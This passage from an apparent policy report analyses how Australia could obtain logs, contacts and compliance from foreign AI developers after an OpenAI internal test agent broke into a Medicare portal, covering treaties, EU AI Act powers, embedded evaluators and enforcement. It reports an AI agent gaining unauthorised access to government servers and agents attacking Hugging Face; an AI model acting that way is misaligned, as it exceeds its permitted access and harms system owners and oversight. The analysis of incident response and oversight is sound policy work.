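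Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. Logs that software writes automatically aren't privileged, but a company may claim privilege for an internal incident report if its lawyers commissioned it. After the Australian telecommunications company Optus lost customers' data in 2022, it claimed privilege for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. The Federal Court rejected the claim because Optus had not shown that legal advice was the review's dominant purpose, and the company lost its appeal in 2024.

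The developer has a better argument about documents that really are privileged. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to a government generally loses the privilege against everyone else. If OpenAI voluntarily gave its lawyers' analysis to the Australian government, private claimants in the United States could demand it too. Investigators can avoid this problem by asking for logs, dates and the names of the people involved, but not the legal analysis.

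Export controls matter mainly when a developer provides more than logs, such as access to restricted technology or model weights. American rules restrict the transfer of some technology to foreigners, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A developer could therefore need a licence to show it to an Australian inspector in San Francisco. The rules on intrusion software make exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, which should cover most of what an affected agency needs from a log. Model weights are more sensitive. The Biden administration introduced controls on them in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind them, so a developer would have to check the current rules before sending any weights abroad.

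None of these objections is a good reason to withhold the log of one run from the agency that the run affected. They are stronger arguments against giving an inspector access to everything.

### How to obtain evidence held in the United States

Governments designed most existing routes for police seeking a suspect's emails or bank records. The Medicare case is unusual because the evidence is the developer's record of its own agent, with no customer involved, and because nobody has formally alleged a crime.

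OpenAI may voluntarily give a foreign government the log of a test agent. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what communications and cloud providers may reveal about their customers' messages, but this doesn't prevent OpenAI from sending the log, because a test agent has no customer. Since disclosure is voluntary, OpenAI may also send only part of the log or stop answering.

**Mutual legal assistance** is the formal route between governments, under a treaty that Australia and the United States signed in 1997. It would go roughly as follows:

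1. Australian police open an investigation into a particular offence.
2. They ask the American authorities to have the records frozen. US law lets the authorities order a communications or cloud provider to preserve records for 90 days, and to extend this for another 90.
3. The Attorney-General's Department in Canberra sends a request to the US Department of Justice.
4. An American prosecutor obtains a subpoena, court order or warrant.
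5. The company hands over the records, and the Department of Justice forwards them.

An American court can order a company to produce its own business records, so the route covers an internal agent's logs. The preservation step is less certain, because OpenAI could argue that it isn't acting as a communications or cloud provider when it tests its own model. The route is also slow. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests took about ten months on average. At that speed, if Australia had asked on the day Albanese disclosed the breach, it would have received the log in late July 2027.

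The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime to which both countries belong, speeds up the preservation of data. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point. Under Article 29, one country can ask another to preserve stored computer data, a term broad enough to cover agent logs, for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a full request. However, the preservation request has to name the offence under investigation, and preservation by itself does not let the requesting country read the log.

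**The US–Australia CLOUD Act agreement**, in force since January 2024, lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American providers, but it does not suit this case. It covers only data that a company holds as a provider of services to the public, such as messages and files it stores for users. It is also limited to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, while Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data has a maximum of two. An Australian order also may not target a US person, which under the CLOUD Act includes a company incorporated in the United States. The agreement could help if a customer outside the United States used an OpenAI agent to commit a serious crime, because the target would then be the customer.

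**The EU's e-Evidence Regulation** has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor or judge in one member state order a provider that serves Europeans to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever the data is stored. The order goes to the provider's establishment or legal representative in the EU. Australia can't use the system, which is open only to EU authorities in criminal proceedings. Even a European prosecutor might not get the log of an internal test, because the orders concern data about services the company offers in the EU.

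**The UN Convention against Cybercrime** would set up another network for preserving and sharing electronic evidence, again only for criminal matters. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to come into force. It had very few in early 2026 and is unlikely to have reached 40 yet, but the UN's treaty register has the current count. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, and while it stays out, the convention won't help other governments get logs from developers in San Francisco.

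| Route | Covers the log of an internal agent? | Works if nobody alleges a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Mutual legal assistance | Yes | No |
| Budapest Convention | Yes, but only to freeze it | No |
| CLOUD Act agreement | No | No |
| EU e-Evidence | Doubtful; closed to Australia | No |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Probably, if it comes into force and the US joins | No |

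According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry in a written answer that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia had to rely on voluntary disclosure because it had no criminal investigation on which to base a treaty request, not because the United States had refused one.

Services Australia could have made that report itself, and a taskforce was supposed to consider whether to refer the matter to the police. Officials may have doubted that there was an offence to report. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law (*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, Boston 25 News). The basic access offence applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The model is not a person, and as far as anyone knows,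 no one at OpenAI intended it to break in.

Police can open an investigation without being sure that a crime took place, so the government could require agencies to report every such entry to them. But this would have a serious drawback as a way of obtaining logs, because an engineer who might otherwise explain a log over the phone would have to worry about becoming a suspect, and the company's lawyers would probably tell her to say nothing.

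### Powers that need no suspected crime

A regulator can often demand information just to check whether a company is following the rules. The European Commission has had this power over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require documents and any further information it needs to assess whether a provider complies.

The AI Office used the power within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. His law firm represents AI providers, so he has probably seen one. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday, which may be when the news spread. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner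 for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

One set of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned training data and copyright. The other covered the security of developers' models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the recipients. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include reporting serious incidents.

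The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with outside experts and, if necessary, access to source code. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

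To get the log of one internal run under these powers, the Commission would have to show that it needed the log to assess compliance. The company might reply that the Act does not cover a model it never meant to release. The Commission has a good answer if the same security team and controls also protect models on the European market. Its position is weaker if it wants to question staff or enter offices. According to Mondaq, the AI Office's powers to conduct interviews and inspect premises apply to certain AI systems, such as those a provider builds on its own model, and a company could argue that they don't extend to an experimental model in a laboratory.

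A foreign regulator may also be able to ask a US federal court for help. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code allows the court to order a person or company to produce documents or give testimony for use in a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court decided that the European Commission counted as a tribunal when it ruled on competition complaints, and that a case did not need to have started if one was within reasonable contemplation. The law applies even if no crime is alleged, and it covers any business records that aren't privileged. The court may still refuse, as the lower court eventually did in the Intel case.

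Australia could try this route once it has an AI regulator that decides cases. The announced plan falls slightly short of that. The penalties that Information Age lists would apply to refusing independent checks of a model, for example, but not to refusing to hand over a log after an incident. Unless the bill adds a penalty for that, the regulator could fine a company for sending its notice late but might have to rely on the company to provide the evidence voluntarily.

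### Evaluators inside the company

The Australian parliamentary committee wants evaluators embedded in AI companies before anything goes wrong. According to Piper Alderman, its final report envisages giving them "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. They would have to report the risks and incidents they found to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

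The main advantage for an investigation is speed. An evaluator who already has a login and knows the internal tools can open the agent log on the day of a notice, without negotiating over what the company will send. She can also look for records that the company left out of its answer, which is hardly possible from Canberra.

"Employee-like" access needs a definition, because most employees of a large company can't open every system. A new recruit on the product team, for example, would see very little of the security team's work. A statute would have to list what the evaluator may read, including logs of internal runs, monitor alerts and records of who decided what, and say whether she may attend meetings with the company's lawyers. Giving her a copy of the model weights would make little sense, because investigators seldom need one and the weights are what a thief would most want.

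Staffing is another difficulty. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who test models and investigate serious AI incidents. Information Age reports that its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Frontier developers hire the people who can read agent logs well, at salaries that a government department can't match. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer later may also be reluctant to annoy it.

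According to Piper Alderman, developers that train abroad could satisfy the committee by working with the international network of AI safety institutes instead. Ten members, including Australia, Britain and the United States, formed the network in 2024. In practice, an American evaluator might work inside OpenAI and pass her findings to the Australian government. This would spare developers a separate team of inspectors from every country and avoid some of the export control problems.

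It would also make Australia dependent on institutes that often have no power to require access. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. The members set up the network mainly to develop and compare tests of models. None of them has promised to hand over evidence when a company in its country breaks into another member's server, and an institute might hesitate if its own government objected. Australia would need that promise in writing before it could accept an offshore evaluation in place of its own access.

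The inquiries into the Hugging Face attack show how much outsiders can learn with a company's consent. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published reports on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI. METR's investigation covered the agents' reasoning, which the servers they attacked would not have recorded. Neither organisation has legal powers, so both needed OpenAI's agreement to obtain any material it held. METR called its investigation "brief". Outsiders in this position can reach independent conclusions, but they can't compel a company to produce a record it leaves out.

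### How air accident investigators share access

Countries have had to investigate air accidents involving foreign aircraft and manufacturers since the 1940s. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind the international rules on civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring technical advisers.

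These representatives can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and take part in reading the flight recorders. In return, each country must on request give the lead investigators the relevant information it has. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation and French specialists read the recorders. The US National Transportation Safety Board took part with advisers from Boeing and later published its disagreements with the Ethiopian report.

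Under Annex 13, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and countries must keep proceedings about blame or liability separate. Pilots and engineers can speak more freely to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. Courts and regulators can still act, but they have to collect their own evidence, and the rules restrict their use of material such as cockpit recordings.

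If these rules had applied to the Medicare case, Australia would have led the investigation. The United States would have appointed a representative, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers, and would have had to supply the information it held even if nobody had alleged a crime.

AI incidents differ from plane crashes in where the evidence is. After a crash, the flight recorders are usually in the country that leads the investigation, which can collect and secure them. In the Medicare case, the closest equivalent was the agent log, which OpenAI held. The American government did not have a copy either, so requiring it to share what it held would not have produced the log. An AI version of Annex 13 would have to require the home country to make the developer preserve the log and hand over a copy.

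A second difference is the number of cases. Airlines have few serious accidents, and a full investigation often takes a year or more. By October 2026, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations. Countries could reserve joint investigations for cases in which an agent ran commands on a government server or attacked several countries, and handle the rest by sharing a log and talking by phone.

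Australia has a small domestic institution of this kind, the Cyber Incident Review Board, created by the Cyber Security Act 2024. The Board examines serious or novel cyber incidents without assigning blame, and it can require the organisations involved to produce documents. An AI agent breaking into a government portal while looking for a statistic seems novel enough to qualify. But the Board reviews an incident only after the immediate response is over, so it could explain the Medicare entry but could not help while an agent was still active.

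## Emergency contacts, local representatives and channels between governments

When an agent is still active on someone else's server, the server's owner can disconnect the machine, but only whoever runs the agent can stop it and check where else it has gone. For an internal model, that is the developer. The owner therefore has to reach someone at the company who is awake, can find the run and has the authority to switch it off without asking anyone. The company's lawyer in the host country and its head of public policy cannot do this.

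### Three different jobs

A law that tells developers to "name a contact" could mean any of three jobs.

| | Technical contact | Executive | Local representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the agent, freeze the logs, explain what happened | Speak for the company and make promises on its behalf | Receive legal notices in the host country |
| Authority | To end a run or cut its internet access without approval | To release information and commit staff and money | A written mandate, so that a notice to the representative counts as a notice to the company |
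| Availability | Day and night, within minutes | Within a few hours | Office hours |
| Deputies | A rota with at least two people on call | A named deputy with the same powers | A firm rather than one person, with a successor ready before the mandate ends |

The technical contact's authority to act matters most. An engineer who needs a vice-president's approval to stop an expensive training run will hesitate, especially if the warning comes from a foreign official she doesn't know. The company should decide in advance that on-call staff may stop a run on reasonable suspicion and that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

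Governments also ask for commitments that an engineer can't make. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, which is a decision for an executive. Separating the two jobs also lets the engineer look for the agent without having to take calls from ministers.

Time zones make the rota necessary. In September, nine-to-five offices in Canberra and San Francisco are open at the same time for one hour a day, four days a week. A technical contact working California office hours would be off duty for nearly all of the Australian working day.

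### How contact failed on both sides

OpenAI had people who could reach the Australian government. IT Brief Australia's *OpenAI hires Brent Thomas to lead public policy in ANZ* (2026) reports that the company hired a Sydney-based head of policy in March. An email released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that an official there received a confidential briefing when OpenAI was about to announce its Australian office. OpenAI could therefore reach a named official about its new office, but it reported a break-in to a public inbox.

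The company sent that email at 9.42 on a Wednesday morning in San Francisco, which was the middle of the night in Canberra. Information Age's timeline shows no follow-up by the company before the Australian Signals Directorate got in touch six days later, on 16 September. A phone call on the first day would probably have saved most of those six days.

Contact between leaders did not help either, because Altman did not know about the breach when he met Marles in early September. An executive contact is useful only if the company's staff keep that person informed.

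Kwon agreed with the committee that OpenAI should have contacted ministers directly, according to KBC. That would have been an improvement, but a minister's office can't repair a server and may be closed at night. OpenAI needed a number it could call at any hour, answered by someone who knew which agency to alert.

Government staff treated the email as an ordinary report of a flaw, which was how OpenAI had worded it. On 14 September Services Australia's security chief, McDonald, gave other executives a "heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Two days later, with the flaw confirmed, the agency planned to brief the minister's office at a regular catch-up. When one of the minister's staff asked on 19 September whether the AI Safety Institute knew, McDonald replied that the initial effort had gone into verifying and mitigating the flaw, and offered to "circle back with them next week".

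Gallagher said in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. The briefing came 12 days after the email.

### What each side should provide

A statute could require every frontier developer to register:

- a telephone number that reaches the technical contact at any hour, with a maximum time to answer of perhaps 15 minutes;
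- an executive and a deputy, whom the security team must brief as soon as it identifies a reportable incident;
- a local representative with a street address;
- a cryptographic key, so that officials can check that a message really comes from the company.

The government should provide one telephone number and one address for written notices, both staffed day and night. It should publish them, because a small foreign developer that has never registered may also need them. A person should acknowledge each notice within an hour, and the duty officer should have the home number of a security official at each agency. Officials also need a cryptographic key or similar means of proving their identity.

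The Australian Signals Directorate already runs a 24-hour cyber security hotline, mainly for people and organisations under attack. The government could extend it to AI developers and give staff instructions for handling a call from a developer whose model is on a server in Australia.

A developer that sends a complete notice to the official channel should count as having notified the government, even if nobody reads the notice until after the weekend. Otherwise the government could fine the developer for a delay that officials caused.

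Website owners can also voluntarily publish a security.txt file, a small text file at a standard address that tells anyone who finds a flaw whom to contact. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical specifications, issued the specification for it in 2022. The file must contain a contact and an expiry date, and it may link to an encryption key. It is useful and easy to set up, but it lists whatever contact the owner chooses. A file for the Medicare portal could have sent OpenAI to the same inbox that staff checked once a day.

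### Representatives in existing law

Existing laws mostly create the third job, because a regulator wants somebody within reach to whom it can write.

| Law | Who must appoint one | What the representative does | If the company appoints nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | A provider outside the EU, before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Checks the technical documentation and keeps it for ten years; answers the AI Office's reasoned requests; cooperates with the authorities | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
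| NIS2, Article 26 | Certain digital services, such as cloud providers and search engines, that serve the EU from outside | Deals with authorities in the company's place | Any member state where the company offers services may take legal action |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 36 | A large foreign AI business with no address or office in South Korea | Submits the results of safety measures; applies for official confirmation of whether a system is "high-impact"; supports compliance | Fine of up to 30 million won, about US$20,000 |

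If a provider's European representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the AI Act, the representative must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. Article 54 exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. It also applies only to models intended for the European market, so a company that trained an agent purely for internal use would not need a representative for it.

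NIS2 does not list AI developers, though one that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider. The directive's most useful provision for an emergency is a register, for which companies must supply the ranges of internet addresses they use and current email addresses and telephone numbers for themselves and their representative. With a similar register of frontier developers, an Australian analyst who saw strange requests in a server log could look up whether they came from a listed company. The register would not help if an AI agent sent the requests through a rented server or somebody else's connection.

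South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, requires a foreign business to appoint a local agent if it passes any of three thresholds in the implementing decree: annual revenue of a trillion won (roughly US$700 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a daily average of a million users in the country. The fine is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The exemption for companies with a Korean office is a worse model for Australia, because OpenAI had an office in Sydney and would have been exempt under a similar rule.

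None of these representatives has to be reachable at all hours or know what an agent is doing. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers online platforms and other internet services, separates two of the roles. A service must name a point of contact through which authorities can reach it electronically, and one based outside the EU must also appoint a legal representative, whom regulators can hold liable for breaches. India's CERT-In also requires a point of contact, but mainly to receive the agency's orders and requests for information.

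### What governments tell each other about nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which works as follows:

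1. The duty falls on the country responsible for the facility, even if a private company runs it.
2. It applies if a release of radioactive material has crossed a border, or may cross one, and could matter for safety in another country.
3. The country must notify "forthwith" the states that are or may be affected. It can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which it must also notify.
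4. The first message covers what happened, when and, where appropriate, the exact location. Later ones cover the cause, the size of the release, the weather, the measurements and any protective measures.
5. Every member must name a contact point that is available continuously and tell the others promptly if it changes.

The convention allows for an incomplete first report. Countries must share the information they have and are expected to send updates, much like companies under the best rules. The weak point is the reporting threshold, because the country where the accident happened judges first whether the release could matter to other countries, and it faces no fine if it judges wrongly.

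The case for such a duty is in one respect stronger for AI, because the affected country may not detect the incident itself. Sweden's instruments detected Chernobyl without Moscow's help, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. An agent's log also records the addresses it contacted, so a country passing on a warning could use the log, rather than wind patterns, to work out who was affected. But governments have no equivalent of the IAEA through which to send such a warning.

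The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, drafted more general rules in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under Article 17, the country where the activity takes place must notify any country likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means". Article 14 lets the notifying country withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but it must still cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can.

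These articles would not have helped Australia much. They never became a treaty, though courts and governments cite some of their principles as customary law. They also cover only activities that risk significant harm "through their physical consequences". An agent that shut down a hospital's power might meet that test, but one that copied program files from a statistics portal would not.

### The channel between the United States and China

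On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the announcement did not define an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

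Experts disagree on what should trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Medicare entry would qualify under Triolo's test but not under Chan's.

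Rivals also need a channel for a different reason than Australia does, mainly so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that this mistake could still happen without shared criteria. Between allies that danger is small, and a message is useful mainly because it lets somebody repair the server.

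Progress has been slow. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The Brazilian newspaper Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that the details were due for discussion in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first round in September.

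Politics could also close the channel. China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a tariff dispute might interrupt it. Politics has interrupted their talks before. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* recounts that the two countries held no maritime safety talks under their 1998 agreement between August 2022 and April 2024, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister.

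### Whether the home country should have to pass on reports

Triolo points out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law for frontier developers. California and New York have state laws, but neither state has to give the Australian government any information.

If Washington did receive the reports, a duty to forward them would cover cases where the developer had not told the victim, perhaps because it could not work out who owned an address. An authority that receives reports from several developers might also see that their agents had exploited the same flaw in several countries, which no single company would know.

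Host countries have good reasons not to rely on the home government to forward incident reports. Forwarding adds a step, and companies may write less frankly if they expect foreign officials to read their reports. The home government may also have an interest in withholding a report. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep security flaws secret so that they can use them, and the US government has a formal process for deciding when to do this. A report describing how to run commands on another country's server would be valuable to these agencies.

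The current American government is also unlikely to accept a broad duty. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

A narrower promise between allies seems more realistic. The developer would still notify the affected country directly. The home authority would ask the developer whether it had done so and, if the authority received no proof within 24 hours, would forward the short first report itself. Australia could seek this in an agreement with the United States, but no Australian statute can impose it on the American government. The 24-hour contact points under the Budapest Convention could not simply take on the task, because they exist for criminal cases.

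### Testing the contacts

A contact list is out of date as soon as someone on it resigns. NIS2 gives companies up to three months to report a change, which is reasonable for a postal address but far too long for an emergency number. A statute could require an update before the person leaves, or within a day if the departure is sudden. It should also require a number assigned to the role, so that calls reach whoever is on duty and not a former employee.

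A regulator can only know that an emergency number works by calling it. The IAEA runs exercises under the nuclear convention. Some simply check that national contact points respond promptly, while others, held every few years, simulate a severe accident. A regulator could begin by calling a developer unannounced at 3am San Francisco time and measuring how long it takes to reach somebody with the power to stop a run. That person could then stop a harmless test run to show that they have that power.

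The government needs to practise too. Officials could send themselves a mock notice on a Friday evening and count the hours until the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office know about it. In September this took nine days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A duty officer in Canberra and an engineer in San Francisco need the same habit.

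An emergency line also attracts impostors. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who posed as police with urgent requests. Someone could impersonate an Australian official to obtain an agent's log, or impersonate OpenAI staff to frighten an agency into closing a service. Because voices can be cloned, a familiar voice on the phone is poor evidence of who is calling.

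The usual defence is to call back:

1. The caller gives a name, an organisation and a reference number, but no sensitive details.
2. The person who took the call hangs up and rings the number in the official register, never one that the caller supplied.
3. Whoever answers confirms the reference number.
4. Both sides then exchange the details over an encrypted connection.

Calling back to confirm a caller's identity takes a few minutes and should not delay repairs. An agency can test whether a flaw exists regardless of who reported it, as Services Australia did. Identity matters more when a company is about to send logs or an agency is about to tell a stranger what an agent reached. If the engineer can see on her own screen that an agent is attacking the address the caller named, she should stop the agent before calling back.

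## How a statute can bind a company based abroad

An Australian statute could order a developer in San Francisco to keep logs, report break-ins and answer its phone at 3am. Whether the developer would have to obey depends on three separate legal questions:

- May Australia make a rule for a company abroad?
- May its courts or regulator decide whether the company broke the rule?
- Can anyone carry out the resulting order if the company's money, staff and records are in California?

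Australia can usually make the rule and can often decide the case. Carrying out the order is much harder.

### Links that justify a rule

In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled on Turkey's prosecution of a French officer who was on watch when his ship collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. The court held that a country may not use its powers on another country's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its own law to events elsewhere. Governments now generally expect some real connection between a country and the conduct it regulates.

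A statute can bind a foreign company that offers a service to people in the country, wherever its servers are. Britain's Online Safety Act covers foreign websites that have a significant number of British users or target the British market. Another basis is physical presence, such as an office, employees or a data centre. A statute can also rely on effects in the country. Australia's computer offences already apply to conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce, so the US government would struggle to object to the principle.

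Australian courts presume that a statute does not apply outside Australia unless its wording shows otherwise, so a bill has to spell out which links to Australia bring a foreign company under it. A court also needs authority over the company to decide a case, and it normally gets that authority when somebody serves the company with legal papers. The Federal Court's rules allow service abroad, and if the company does not respond, the court can hear the case without it.

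| Developer | May Australia make the rule? | May its court decide the case? | Can Australia carry out the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has Australian offices and customers | Yes | Yes | Usually, up to the value of what the company has there |
| Only sells online | Yes, if it offers the service to Australians | Yes, after service abroad | Partly, through customers' payments or by blocking the service |
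| Rents an Australian data centre | Yes | Yes | Partly; the building and the chips may belong to someone else |
| Has no Australian business, but its agent enters an Australian system | Yes, if the statute relies on effects | Probably, though the company may not turn up | Hardly at all |

Even a company with a local office may be hard to fine, because the office often belongs to a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person and does not automatically owe its American parent's fines. A statute could make the parent and subsidiary jointly liable.

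### What "operate in Australia" would cover

The government plans to regulate frontier AI companies that wish to "operate in Australia", but has not defined the phrase. A developer plainly operates there if it has Australian offices and customers, or if it trains models in a Sydney data centre, even if it sells nothing to Australians. A company that only sells subscriptions from abroad could argue that it operates in its home country and that Australians buy from it there. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* refers to businesses "operating in or into Australia", and adding "or into" to the statute would help to settle that argument.

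A developer with no Australian business falls outside the phrase unless breaking into a server counts as operating. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal came fairly close to saying it does in a 2023 case about Clearview AI, a New York company that copies photographs of faces from the web and sells police a tool for searching them. The tribunal decided that Clearview carried on business in Australia because its software kept collecting pictures from servers there. But Clearview did this constantly, and the pictures were its product, so the argument is much weaker for an agent that breaks into one portal while looking for a statistic.

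The Medicare break-in would be covered because OpenAI has a Sydney office and Australian customers, though neither was connected to it. The wording could still leave a gap. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes rules that companies must follow "when operating in Australia". In its October letter, the parliamentary committee proposed reporting duties for developers "deploying models and autonomous agents in Australia", in UA.News' paraphrase. OpenAI could accept that such a law covers the company but argue that it applies only to its Australian operations. The Medicare run used an internal model that OpenAI had not deployed anywhere.

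A safer statute would bind a developer if any of the following is true, and would cover every incident that affects an Australian computer, wherever the model ran:

- it offers a model or service to people in Australia;
- it has an office, staff or computing capacity in Australia;
- its model gains unauthorised access to a computer in Australia, or interferes with one.

The last link can fairly support only some of the duties. Australia can't expect a company with no connection to the country to have registered an emergency contact there or followed its rules on log retention. But once the company knows that its agent has entered an Australian server, Australia can reasonably require it to tell the server's owner, preserve the logs it has and answer questions.

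### Why courts refuse to collect foreign fines

If an Australian court fined an American developer with no property in Australia A$10 million, the regulator would have to ask an American court to collect the money. The American court would almost certainly refuse. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and courts in most countries, including Australia, still follow that rule.

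The reasoning is that a fine is an act of government. A Californian judge who collected an Australian fine would be using American state power to enforce Australian policy, and she would have to choose between enforcing every foreign government's penalties and judging which governments deserve help. California's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines and other penalties. The statute covers only money, so it does not help with orders to hand over logs either.

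By contrast, if Services Australia won compensation from OpenAI in an Australian court for the cost of investigating the entry and replacing the portal, a Californian court could enforce the judgment as an ordinary debt. It would first check that the proceedings were fair and that the Australian court had proper authority over the company. This gives a host country a reason to include a right to recover costs in its statute, though the sum would be modest after an incident like the Medicare entry.

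Governments can also agree to an exception. Under a treaty signed in 2008, Australia and New Zealand enforce each other's civil penalties and some regulatory fines. Australia's free trade agreement with the United States contains a much narrower exception, under which courts generally should not reject a judgment as penal if certain agencies obtained it to repay consumers or investors. Extending that exception to AI incident reporting would need US consent, which seems unlikely under the current administration.

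### What a host country can do within its borders

A court can seize the company's assets in the country, including money in a local bank, equipment and shares in a local subsidiary. It can sometimes order a local business that owes the company money, such as a large customer, to pay the regulator instead. These measures work well only against a company that earns a lot in the country.

Access to the market is often worth more to a company than its local property. Writing about the government's July policy, Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *From Principles to Power Points*, saw a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. Parliament could let the regulator bar a company from selling new models in Australia until it has supplied an overdue report. The company would then have to weigh the report against its Australian sales, and no foreign court would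 need to be involved. (Data-centre approvals and government purchasing can carry conditions too.)

Under the Online Safety Act, the British regulator Ofcom can go further and ask a court to order internet providers to block a service, or payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. But blocking is a poor remedy for agent incidents. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would not stop a test agent in California from sending requests to an Australian server. It would also punish Australian users, including hospitals and schools that rely on ChatGPT, for the company's failure to report an incident. A regulator might reserve blocking for a company that refuses to stop an active agent.

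A statute can also make individuals liable. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information notice, and a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches can go to prison for up to two years. However, a manager who lives in California can mostly avoid this risk by staying out of Britain.

Local staff are easier to prosecute but may not know about an incident. OpenAI's head of policy in Sydney could not have reported the Medicare entry in August unless somebody at headquarters had told him about it. Punishing him for not reporting it would be unfair, and companies might respond by keeping no staff in the country. A fairer offence would cover only what a local officer personally controls, such as failing to pass on a formal notice or giving an answer he knows to be false. The same limit makes sense for an appointed local representative.

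### X and the questions it would not answer

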